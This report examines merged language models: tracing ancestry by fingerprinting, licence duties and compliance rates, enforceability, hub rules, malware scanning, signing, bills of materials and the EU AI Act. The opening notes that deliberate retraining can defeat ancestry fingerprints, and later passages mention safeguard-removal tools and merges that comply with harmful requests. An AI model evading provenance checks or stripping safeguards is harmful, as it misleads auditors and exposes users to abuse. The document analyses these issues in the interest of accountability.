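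Deliberate alteration can defeat any of these fingerprints. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the model's author is not trying to evade the test. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* describes attempts to train away a match in two models. The attempts worked on inputs the attacker knew but not on a private set, and the researchers leave stronger attacks to future work. A negative result therefore never rules out ancestry. A positive result is not conclusive either, because accusers can construct misleading evidence of ownership for some kinds of fingerprint.

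An accusation should start from a suspected parent and a threshold chosen before the test, and the accuser should publish the suspect's score alongside those of other fine-tunes of the same base. The accuser should also report unclear results. Bin Adil and Aamir kept modelDNA's "ambiguous" label for Monarch-7B, a known merge, because lowering the threshold would have mislabelled more ordinary fine-tunes as merges. Upload dates can rule out a parent that did not yet exist, provided they are the original release dates.

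The accused author can often settle the matter by providing the configuration file and any random seed, so that others can rebuild the merge. If billions of rebuilt weights match the published ones to within rounding, the result does not depend on an estimated error rate.

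## What licences require of merge authors and how often they are followed

Tracing a merge's parents makes it possible to check whether the merge's author followed their licences. A licence is a rights holder's permission to use, change or share a work, usually on conditions. Each parent can have a different licence, and the merge's publisher has to meet all the conditions. A parent without a licence is the hardest case, because copyright reserves all rights to the creator by default. In May 2026 the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found that almost 70 per cent of models on Hugging Face had no licence.

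### What six licences require

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences, which allow almost any use of a work if people keep certain notices. Both require people to include the full licence text, give a copyright notice and preserve the attribution of earlier authors, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). Apache 2.0 also requires a note on every changed file. Neither licence limits what people do with a model, and no standard open-source licence can, because the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out discrimination between fields of use. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4 per cent of the top 500 models have permissive licences, so merge authors who choose popular parents often have no use restrictions to pass on.

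Meta's Llama licences are stricter. The main clause of the Llama 3.1 licence, quoted in *llama3.1 license restrictions* by a user who objected to the terms, requires anyone who publishes a derivative to supply a copy of the agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create or improve another published model must also put "Llama" at the start of that model's name. A copy of the agreement on Hugging Face also requires a text file called "Notice" with a prescribed copyright line. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* keeps the naming and notice rules.

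Earlier versions had different terms, which still matter for older merges. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that the Llama 3 licence also required the version number in the name. The Llama 2 text in ScanCode LicenseDB bars people from using the model to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. That ban would not have applied to most merges, because their parents normally share a base.

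Google's Gemma terms, as Laufer and colleagues quoted them in 2025, require anyone who distributes a derivative to give recipients a copy of the agreement. They also forbid some uses, including sexually explicit chatbots, so a Gemma merge made for explicit role-play would break them regardless of its licence tag.

Responsible AI licences, such as the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence of Stable Diffusion 1.5, grant broad permission but ban listed uses. Anyone who makes a derivative has to impose the same bans on its users. CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence written for content such as text and images, requires credit and forbids commercial use.

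| Licence | Notices | Model name | Passing on the terms | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Copyright notice and licence text | No rule | Include the licence | None |
| Apache 2.0 | The same, plus a note on changed files | No rule | Include the licence | None |
| Llama 3.1 and 4 | Notice file and "Built with Llama" | Starts with "Llama" | Include Meta's agreement | Meta's acceptable use policy |
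| Gemma (2025) | Notice file and a note on changed files | No rule | Include Google's agreement and bind users to its limits | List of banned uses |
| OpenRAIL-M | Existing notices and a note on changed files | No rule | Include the licence and bind users to its limits | List of banned uses |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Credit, a link to the licence and a note of changes | No rule | Allow recipients to comply with the original licence | No commercial use |

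Two other Creative Commons conditions can make it unlawful to publish a merge. A "no derivatives" licence forbids sharing changed versions. A "share-alike" licence requires derivatives to keep the same terms and place no further restrictions on recipients.

### A merge of llama3.1 and cc-by-nc-4.0 parents

Suppose someone merges model X, tagged llama3.1, with model Y, tagged cc-by-nc-4.0, and publishes the result under apache-2.0. If the merge works, Y is probably a Llama 3.1 fine-tune too. If so, Y's author had the same obligations to Meta as X's author, and Meta's terms apply to the merge through both parents, although only X is tagged llama3.1.

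| Duty | Source | Under the apache-2.0 tag |
|---|---|---|
| Include Meta's agreement and the Notice file | X | Still applies, and the author can add both files |
| Display "Built with Llama" and start the name with "Llama" | X | Still applies, and the author can do both |
| Follow Meta's acceptable use policy | X | Conflicts, because Apache permits any use |
| Credit Y's creator, link to the licence and note the changes | Y | Still applies, and the author can do all three |
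| Avoid commercial use | Y | Conflicts, because Apache permits commercial use |

The parents' licences do not conflict with each other. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, define a conflict as a duty under one licence that another licence prohibits. Meta permits most commercial use but doesn't require it, so an author who forbids it satisfies both licences. The problem is the Apache tag, which offers permissions that the merge author did not have. A lawful release would need to include:

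- a name starting with "Llama" and a visible "Built with Llama" notice
- Meta's agreement, its acceptable use policy and the Notice file
- credit to Y's creator, with links to Y and to CC BY-NC 4.0
- a statement that the author changed the weights by merging them
- a statement that both sets of terms apply together and that commercial use is forbidden.

The author could still release their own scripts under Apache. They could also ask Y's creator to permit commercial use, though Meta's terms would still apply.

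Tagging a merge with both parents' licences is more honest than tagging it apache-2.0 alone, but can still mislead. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, found 48 models tagged both apache-2.0 and cc-by-nc-4.0. They traced the most downloaded one to a merge of Mistral 7B Instruct, which is under Apache, and a non-commercial fine-tune. The merge's author had listed both parents' licences. The researchers think both were meant to apply, but a reader could take the tags as a choice and pick Apache. There is no way to show in the Hub's metadata which is meant. The uploader of another model with two licences asked Hugging Face for guidance and reported that the company had no official position.

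Longer chains produce conflicts that are harder to resolve. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced 19 ancestors of NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1, whose metadata lists three parents. The ancestors include Meta's Llama 3; a second model, licensed under CC BY-NC 4.0; and Llama-3-Soliloquy, licensed under the share-alike CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. The merge's name starts with "Neural", which breaks the Llama 3 naming rule, but renaming it would not make it compliant. On a strict reading, no release could satisfy both Meta's licence, which requires authors to pass on its use restrictions, and a share-alike licence, which forbids extra restrictions. Judging by its name, Soliloquy is itself a Llama 3 fine-tune, so the conflict existed before anyone merged it.

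### How often licences change

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that they differed in 14.98 per cent of pairs. Most changes were from restrictive to permissive licences. When Gemma's terms were replaced, for example, the new licence was most often Apache or MIT.

The paper doesn't specify whether these pairs include merges. They cannot all be fine-tunes, because the dataset has far fewer fine-tuning links than pairs, but the paper's stated focus is one-to-one relations. Including merges would make little difference to the overall rate, because they make up only 4 per cent of declared links on the Hub, according to slides for Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*. With that mix, the rate for the other pairs would be between 11.4 per cent (if every merge changed licence) and 15.6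 per cent (if none did). We can therefore learn almost nothing about merge authors from the overall figure.

Stalnaker and colleagues found a higher rate of change, 24 per cent of 274,104 pairs, but they also counted pairs in which only one model had a licence. Only the parent had one in 19,435 pairs, and only the child in 10,548. Excluding these pairs gives a rate of at least 14.9 per cent, almost the same as Laufer and colleagues' figure.

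The most common change, in 11,001 pairs (16.6 per cent of all differences), was from cc-by-nc-4.0 to apache-2.0, which removes the ban on commercial use. The paper's text gives 30.19 per cent, but that is the share among pairs with entirely different licences. Another 7,427 pairs changed from apache-2.0 to cc-by-nc-4.0. Apache generally allows authors to put stricter terms on their own changes, so a count of changed licences overstates the number of violations. The 1,180 children of "no derivatives" models that dropped this condition are a clearer problem, because if a fine-tune counts as a derivative, their authors had no right to publish them under any licence.

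Han and colleagues reported merges separately in their study of 908,449 models with declared relatives. The table gives percentages, and a link between two models counts as flagged if the study's automatic rules found a problem with either model.

| Type of link | Flagged | Parents without a licence | Children without a licence | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
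| Merge | 86.53 | 35.86 | 62.50 | 3.03 |
| Fine-tune | 40.93 | 10.22 | 25.92 | 8.05 |

The rules behind the 86.53 per cent figure flag missing or inconsistent licence information, which was by far the most common problem across the whole study. Han and colleagues present the results as warnings rather than legal findings, so the figure is not a rate of proven violations. Many of the missing licences may come from authors who upload mergekit's draft model card without adding a licence tag.

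Missing licences also help explain why merge authors appear less likely than fine-tuners to replace restrictive terms with permissive ones, since a merge without a licence cannot have a permissive tag. If the percentages all refer to links, the gap is much smaller among links with a licensed child, where replacements occurred in about 8 per cent of merge links and 11 per cent of fine-tuning links.

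### Compliance beyond the tag

A model can have the correct licence tag and still not comply with the licence. Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 473 of 3,335 models tagged llama3 (14.2 per cent) had names beginning with "llama3". Their search seems to have required that exact string, in which case it would have rejected names beginning with "Llama-3". Even so, at most 72.6 per cent could comply, because the rest did not have "llama" anywhere in their names.

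Uploaders seldom meet even the few conditions that permissive licences set. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models with MIT, Apache or BSD tags that other people had built into applications. The full licence text was missing from 95.8 per cent of them, and only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. A merge author can easily add the standard Apache text but cannot preserve a copyright notice that the parent's uploader never wrote.

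Restrictive terms disappear even more often when developers build models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that licences written for AI models, such as Meta's and OpenRAIL, carried over in only 4.2 per cent of steps from a model to an application. One application with no declared licence used the Instruct version of SOLAR-10.7B, whose CC BY-NC 4.0 licence bans commercial use, but nothing in the application's own record warned users of the ban. The study covers popular models with declared training data, so it may not represent obscure merges.

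### Whether anyone could enforce the terms

It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that it probably does not under US law. Copyright requires a human author, and an algorithm sets the weights. Even if a court accepted the developer as the author, it might treat the weights as functional, and copyright does not protect function. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* also considers protection unlikely, but notes that there is no settled precedent.

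The case for protecting a merge as a new work looks even weaker, because its author chooses the parents and a few settings, and a formula calculates the rest. If nobody owns the weights, users don't need the permission that the merge author's apache-2.0 tag grants.

European law may also protect weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that the EU's database right could cover them, including the weights of a fine-tune. Because this right protects investment rather than creativity, it would favour companies that spent heavily on pretraining over someone who merged models in a few minutes.

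A licence can also bind people as a contract, but only if they agreed to it. Some hub pages make visitors acknowledge the terms before downloading, and a merge author who accepted Meta's agreement this way would find it hard to deny having done so. Someone who downloads the finished merge from a page with only an apache-2.0 tag has not agreed to Meta's terms. US courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that people never saw. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an appeals court refused to hold users to a software licence they could find only by scrolling past the download button.

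The table sets out the likely position under US law for three people in the two-parent case, leaving aside the European database right.

| Person | If copyright protects the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Merge author who accepted Meta's agreement | Meta could sue for infringement or breach of contract | Meta could sue only for breach of contract |
| Merge author who downloaded Y without agreeing to any terms | Y's creator could sue for infringement | Y's creator probably has no claim |
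| User who saw only the apache-2.0 tag | Both could sue for infringement, even if the user acted in good faith | Neither probably has a claim |

Creative Commons licences impose no conditions on uses that are lawful without permission. If copyright doesn't cover a model's weights, a Creative Commons licence's ban on commercial use of those weights has no effect.

Even where copyright applies, the remedy depends on which licence term was broken. Under US law, breaking a condition, which limits the permission itself, can be infringement, but breaking a covenant, which is a promise, normally leads only to a contract claim. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court treated the attribution terms of an open-source software licence as enforceable conditions. No equivalent ruling settles whether Meta's naming rule is a condition or a covenant. If it is a covenant, Meta would have the difficult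 task of showing what it lost because a merge's name began with "Neural".

Few rights holders have both the means and the motive to sue. Meta could afford a case but has little to gain from pursuing a hobbyist. The creator of a small fine-tune may care more about credit but not know that the merge exists. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) describes compliance-checking tools as severely lacking and notes that small organisations may struggle to find out how others use their models. Ancestry tests could help them find a suspected merge, but not show whether its users had broken the licence terms.

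Disputes can also end without a ruling. According to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, the company Cursor used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 through a third-party host. The model's licence requires attribution in large-scale commercial use. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised partnership. The two companies seem to have resolved the matter between themselves, so the case does not show what a court would enforce.

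Owners of training data may have separate claims of their own. A merge author cannot remove those claims by choosing a permissive licence, since nobody can license rights they do not hold. Jewitt and colleagues recount that Anthropic settled a case over pirated books for $1.5 billion. That case concerned copying books and keeping the copies, so it does not establish that someone who only merges weights would be liable.

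### What a licence cannot make an author do

None of the six licences requires a merge author to test the finished model's safeguards. Restrictions on use apply to what people do with a model, not to how it responds to requests. A merge that complies with most harmful requests could therefore meet every licence term until someone used it for a banned purpose.

Meta's acceptable use policy comes closest to imposing a safety duty, because it requires people to tell users about known dangers. An author whose tests show that a merge's safeguards have failed would have something to disclose, but one who never tests may know of no danger. The MIT and Apache licences protect authors more, because they offer the work "as is", without a warranty.

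A developer could write a licence that requires tests before anyone publishes a derivative. The requirement would bind only descendants of that developer's models and would be as hard to enforce as existing licence terms. If it restricted who could share the model, the licence would also not fit the standard definition of open source. Licences written specifically for models can have terms that suit model weights better, but developers still have to adopt them. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* discusses one such licence, the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW 1.1.

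Licences do more to make authors disclose parents. "Built with Llama" identifies the family, and a proper Creative Commons credit can lead readers to a particular fine-tune. But none of the six requires the base_model field, the parents' shares or the configuration file needed to rebuild the merge. Copyleft software licences such as the GPL require source code, and a merge's configuration file is arguably its source. In *Please review revised ModelGo licenses* (2025), a review of proposed model licences for the Open Source Initiative, the lawyer Pamela Chestek was "skeptical that copyleft is a workable concept for models". Her main concern was models trained on another model's outputs, where there may be no copied weights to show that the licence applies.

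## Model cards, hub rules and signed records

A hub can require more of merge authors than a licence can, because everyone who uploads a model has to accept the hub's terms. Hugging Face could make authors name a merged model's parents or test its safeguards. It currently requires neither, and its binding rules mainly concern illegal content, abuse and malware.

### What uploaders must do

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) makes uploaders solely responsible for their content and requires them to have the right to publish it. The content "must not be misleading or unlawful", and the company can remove it at any time. Listing false parents probably breaks the rule against misleading content, but leaving the parent field empty probably does not.

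The terms also forbid users to remove references to a licence that comes with someone's content, so a merge author who drops a parent's licence may break the terms even if copyright does not protect the weights. People who make a repository public agree to let all users create derivative works "through our Services and functionalities". This could help someone who merges a parent that has no licence, but it may not cover merges that people make on their own computers.

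The content policy is part of the same agreement. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the text, dates the version in force in October 2026 to April 2025. Before uploading, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that others could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This is the closest the policy comes to requiring tests. But the archive lists it as a duty of Australian users, and the wording doesn't make clear whether someone uploading a text-only merge would have to run any tests.

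Stokel-Walker reports that the policy also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A merge whose safeguards failed by accident was not designed for these purposes, so the ban would not obviously apply to it, even if it answered many harmful requests.

Hugging Face recommends that a model card describe the model's intended uses, limitations, training, data and test results, but authors can publish a model without a card. Its employees sometimes ask for missing details one repository at a time. In *Add base_model metadata*, for example, davanstrien proposed the missing parent entry for another user's model, and the owner accepted it.

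| Record or control | Status | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Recommended | Uploader |
| base_model field | Recommended | Uploader |
| "Merge" relation on the page | Automatic if the field lists several parents | The Hub, unless the uploader sets it |
| "Merge" tag | Optional | Uploader, often through the merging tool |
| Audience warning | Optional | Uploader, sometimes at the request of staff |
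| Access gate | Optional | Uploader |
| Right to publish the content | Required | Uploader vouches for it |

### Warnings, gates and removals

A "not-for-all-audiences" tag puts a warning in front of a model's page. Visitors can click through the warning or turn off all such warnings in their Hugging Face settings. Staff can also propose the tag, as no-mad did for one repository in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. Most uncensored models lack the warning. It also covers every kind of sensitive material, so visitors can't tell from it whether a merge's safeguards work.

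An access gate makes visitors accept conditions before they download the files. Stokel-Walker found one on an uncensored version of GLM-5.3. Hugging Face had removed a model for offensive hacking from the same uploader. A gate applies to a single repository, so someone who accepts Meta's conditions, downloads two Llama models and merges them can upload the result without a gate, and the next user will see no conditions.

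Gates also frustrate users. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) labelled the topics of 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Access and licensing accounted for 28.3 per cent of the topics in threads about general language models, compared with 6.3 per cent for models that also handle images or audio. The Llama family was the main source of trouble among the language models, and their share is probably high because seven of the 21 were Meta's.

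Anyone can report a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the user picks a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working or other), and the report opens a public discussion. None of the reasons refers specifically to false or missing parents, so a complaint about them would have to go under "legal issue" or "other".

A creator who thinks a merge infringes their copyright can instead send a takedown notice. If the merge's author replies with a valid counter-notification, the creator has 14 US business days to take legal action. Hugging Face therefore doesn't have to judge the ancestry evidence, but the procedure is useful only to a creator prepared to go to court.

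Hugging Face does not enforce its policy consistently. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the models whose addresses a journalist had sent it. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the non-profit AI Forensics on the platform's nine most popular image-editing tools. Seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request, and only 3 per cent of the tools in the wider audit had any moderation. These image tools are easier to moderate than a language merge with weak safeguards, because a single test picture can reveal the breach.

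Removing a model from one hub can leave copies behind, and it can also push the model to another hub. Civitai, a hub for image generators, banned models of real people in May 2025. Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced models from Civitai to new uploads on Hugging Face. ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, uses cards much like Hugging Face's. Ollama comes closer to requiring a parent field, since every model's recipe must include a line naming its source. But the source can be a weights file on the author's own computer, so a merge author can fill in the line without naming a parent.

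### What the cards contain

The cards that authors do write are mostly short. In the data collected by Laufer and colleagues, the median card had about 238 words and the shortest had 11 characters. A parent's card was roughly twice as long as its child's, a difference of about 5,000 characters. This comparison counts each parent once for every child it has, so a few well-documented releases from large companies carry a lot of weight. A child's card can also be shorter for a good reason, such as linking to the parent's card for shared details.

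Laufer and colleagues found the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in the cards of about 30 per cent of derived models, but only in fine-tunes and adapters, not in merges. Their search would miss a card generated entirely by mergekit, because the template in Goddard's code for the tool opens with "This is a merge of pre-trained language models" and contains neither phrase. The result therefore doesn't show that people who merge models write their own cards.

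Popular models tend to have better cards. Wu and colleagues compared the most popular tenth of their models with the least popular 80 per cent and found that the popular models had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers. They also cite a study that scored cards from 0 to 5, in which the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or well-known developers may have both more users and better documentation. These findings don't help much with tracing, because none of the 31 features that Wu and colleagues measured was whether a card names the model's parents.

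### Immediate parents and earlier ancestors

A merge can have a better record of its parents than most fine-tunes and still be almost impossible to trace. MrRobotoAI's D7 is a linear merge whose card gives the full recipe. It lists four parents, C3, C4-R, C5 and L2, each with a weight of 1.0, which amounts to a quarter each. Anyone with the four parents could rebuild D7 exactly. But all four are also MrRobotoAI's models, and you can't tell from their names what went into them. The card's heading, "merge 12,987", suggests that D7 is part of a very long series of merges.

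The gap arises because mergekit, at least in Goddard's version of the code, does not open the parents' cards when it drafts a new one. A reader has to visit four more pages to find D7's grandparents, and further pages to trace any grandparent that is itself a merge.

The chance of recovering a whole ancestry falls quickly with each generation. Suppose every merge has two parents and each card has a 90 per cent chance of listing them correctly. Tracing three generations back means reading 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 cards, and the chance that all seven are correct is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. With four parents each, as in D7, it means reading 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 cards, and the chance drops to 11 per cent. Mergekit could help by copying each parent's list of ancestors into the new card, so the record would survive if a parent disappeared.

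A base_model entry also names a repository, not a specific version of its files. If the owner of C3 replaced its weights, D7's card would still look correct, but someone who followed the recipe with the new weights would get a different model.

### What the file scans look for

Hugging Face already scans every upload for malware automatically. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the company runs each file through the antivirus program ClamAV whenever someone changes a repository. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove it. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

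The best-known danger is pickle, the default format for weights in the machine-learning library PyTorch. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored data, which the computer carries out when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that steals passwords, for example. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes how the Hub shows which outside code each pickle file would import, so that users can spot anything suspicious.

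Several security companies add their own checks. Protect AI's scanner looks for known exploits in pickle and other formats. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file, because such code is not always malicious (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). VirusTotal (2025) announced a similar collaboration. But Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that people who download models have "little to no protection" against malicious files, noting that the Hub's built-in scanners only put a small label next to an unsafe file.

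The safer format, safetensors, stores numbers and a description of their layout but no instructions to run. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the Hub can at best flag older PyTorch files that look suspicious.

None of these scanners tests how the model responds to harmful requests. Suppose the merge with weights (1.05, 2.15) in the earlier example refuses such requests and the merge with weights (1.2, 2.4) complies with them. Each file contains two numbers and no code, so both pass every scan. Conversely, a merge with excellent safeguards could come in a pickle file that installs a virus.

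### Signing a model

A cryptographic signature lets users check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, describes a signature format for models of any type or size. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a program called model-signing, which the project built with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. It works as follows:

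1. The program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a different one.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in with an identity such as a company email address, and the program signs the whole manifest under that identity.
4. Sigstore records the event in a public log. New entries can only go at the end, so nobody can quietly alter an old one.
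5. A user downloads the model and its signature and tells the program which publisher to expect. The program checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

IBM signs models in this way under the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com. If someone uploaded an altered copy with IBM's signature file, the hashes would not match. If they signed the copy themselves, the signature would show an identity other than IBM's.

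An author could merge A and C, write in the card that the parents were A and B, and sign the folder. Every check would succeed, because the files are exactly the ones the author signed.

| Claim about a signed merge | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|
| The files are unchanged since signing | True |
| The named identity signed them | True, unless someone stole the account |
| The parents on the card are the real ones | Only that the signer published this list |
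| The parents' licences permit the merge | Nothing |
| The merge refuses harmful requests | Nothing |

The signature would still be useful in a dispute because it covers the card along with the weights, so the author could not plausibly blame someone else for the false entry. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the program's own description, its developers hope to store model card information in the signed statement. This would help software read the declared parents but would not make it harder for authors to lie about them.

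Signing also makes honest corrections more awkward. If another user's merge had been signed when thesunday added a parent entry to its card, the edit would have changed the card's hash, and the merge would have failed the check until its author signed it again. A parent's signature also doesn't pass to its child. Merging and quantizing both produce new files with new hashes, so the person who publishes the result has to sign it again.

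The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) acknowledges that signed claims can be false. It proposes that users decide which identities to trust, and trust an identity less after a false claim. This gives IBM a strong reason to be accurate, because it has a reputation to lose. The incentive is weaker for a hobbyist using a pseudonym, who can open a new account.

### Bills of materials

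A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Companies use such lists to find out, for instance, which of their products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials does the same for a model. Two established formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and their datasets. For a merge M of parents A and B, a useful bill would take five steps:

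1. Identify M by its name, version and file hashes.
2. Add an entry for each parent, with its repository, version, file hashes and licence.
3. Attach the configuration file, the version of mergekit and any random seed.
4. Link to the parents' own bills, and mark a parent's ancestry as unknown if it has none.
5. Sign the bill together with the weights.

The hashes in the second step solve the problem of a parent that changes after the merge. If A is deleted, anyone who finds a surviving copy can still use the hashes to confirm that it is the same file.

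Once the first three steps are complete, other people can check the declared parents by rebuilding the merge, which requires only arithmetic. Rebuilding a fine-tune means repeating its training, which is expensive, requires the original data and may still not give the same weights. Readers could therefore verify every merge in a bill for D7, but for the fine-tunes beneath those merges they would have to trust whoever made them or compare the weights statistically.

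If few authors write bills, most entries will end at "unknown". Mergekit could fill in nearly everything in the first three steps automatically, since it already has the files and the recipe, but the fourth step depends on other people.

### What a hub could check at upload

The simplest rule would be a compulsory field where uploaders name the model's parents, state that it has none, or state that they are unknown. Like the Open LLM Leaderboard's filters, the rule could not stop uploaders from lying, but anyone hiding a parent would have to make a false statement instead of leaving an ambiguous blank.

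A hub could then test the statement. The table estimates the computing time this would take, based on the 733,656 new repositories that Wu and colleagues reported for the 181 days up to 28 February 2026, or about 4,050 a day. It assumes two minutes to read a fingerprint, as in modelDNA, and ten minutes to install a model before testing it, as Lin and colleagues estimated.

| Check | What it could catch | Computers running day and night |
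|---|---|---|
| Compulsory parent field | Blank entries | Practically none |
| Comparison of layer sizes with the named parents | Impossible parents for an averaged merge | Practically none |
| Fingerprint of the weights | A wrong family and some wrong parents | About 6 |
| Test of the safeguards | Weak refusals of plain harmful requests | At least 28, plus the time for the tests |

The real numbers would be lower, because many repositories contain only adapters or quantized copies. Hugging Face, which NVIDIA agreed to buy for $12.9 billion in September 2026 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), could easily afford fingerprinting. Testing safeguards would cost much more, because large models need expensive graphics processors and a fair test includes the parent models.

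Staff would probably cost more than computing. If a fingerprint check wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 4,050 daily uploads, staff would have to review about 40 false alarms a day. Closely related fine-tunes would be the hardest to sort out.

Open-source developers have several reasons to object. Mistaken flags affect people who have done nothing wrong, which was Walmart-the-bag's complaint about the leaderboard. A company may have merged a private model that it does not want to identify. Some volunteers would find the paperwork tiresome and move to a hub that requires less, and the original hub would lose the records they now provide. The frustration with Meta's access gates suggests that extra steps put people off.

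Other objections concern what a hub would do with the results. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the safeguard-removal program Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine", and calls the safeguards censorship. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make such programs possible, said he felt "a bit torn". Weidmann's argument counts against banning models that fail a safety test, but it has little force against requiring their uploaders to name the parents truthfully, because that rule would leave the models online.

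Huang has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to "every model builder", and the hub could check models' declared parents without breaking that promise. It could accept every lawful upload and show the result on the model's page, as it already does for malware scans. Labels could distinguish models whose weights match their declared parents, models that nobody has checked, and models whose weights suggest a different family.

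## What the law requires of merge authors in the EU and elsewhere

Hubs can remove a merged model, and governments can fine its author. The EU AI Act is the law most likely to apply to a merge, because it regulates general-purpose AI models as well as finished products. It places duties on a model's provider, the person or body responsible for the model on the EU market. An ordinary merge author is probably not a provider, mainly because merging takes so little computing.

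The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes another developer's model becomes its provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. It published them in July 2025 and formally adopted them in November. Paragraph numbers in the November text are three lower from the part on modified models onwards.

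### From upload to provider

Someone who merges other developers' models becomes a provider only if three conditions hold:

1. The merge is a general-purpose AI model.
2. The author supplies it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity.
3. The merging significantly changes the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission includes any model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs, and the total is the model's training compute. For large language models of the ordinary, dense kind, the guidelines give the approximation

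C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, such as Llama 3 8B, took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the threshold. A merge of two of its fine-tunes would almost certainly be general-purpose, because it would normally keep the general abilities of its parents.

The number of weights is a poor guide to whether a model is general-purpose. One of the Commission's unnamed examples has 3.8 billion weights but took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Another has 600 million weights and took 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer used eleven times as much text. The compute threshold isn't decisive either. A merge of models below it would still be general-purpose if it performed a wide range of tasks competently, but a merge that had lost all but one narrow ability would not be.

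The second condition probably excludes many hobbyists. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public hub as an example of placing it on the market, and a free download can qualify, but the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which occasional supply by a hobbyist does not normally count as commercial. Relevant factors include how regularly people supply a product and what they intend. A start-up that publishes a merge to advertise its services is probably acting commercially, while a student who uploads one for fun probably isn't. MrRobotoAI, whose card for D7 has the heading "merge 12,987", appears to supply merges regularly but may have no business.

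Authors outside the EU can be providers too. A developer who first supplies a model elsewhere can avoid responsibility for products that others later bring into the EU, but only by clearly excluding distribution and use there. The company that builds the model into a product for the EU market then becomes the provider. A notice on a hub page excluding the EU might not be enough if people there can still download the files.

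Hosting a merge does not make a hub its provider. In the Commission's example, if actor A develops a model and uploads it to a repository that actor C hosts, A is the provider. Hugging Face would therefore be the provider of models it develops and releases, but not of other people's merges. If a group develops a model, the provider is usually the group's coordinator but may be the group itself.

### The one-third test

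The third condition excludes nearly all merge authors, including commercial ones. It applies to downstream modifiers, meaning people other than the original provider who change a general-purpose model. Paragraph 60 of the guidelines (63 in the July version) gives an indicative test for when the modifier becomes the provider of the changed model:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

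For the model with 8 billion weights, the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Averaging two models of that size takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations in total. More parents or a more complicated formula might bring the total to about 10¹¹. The threshold is about 2.4 trillion times that.

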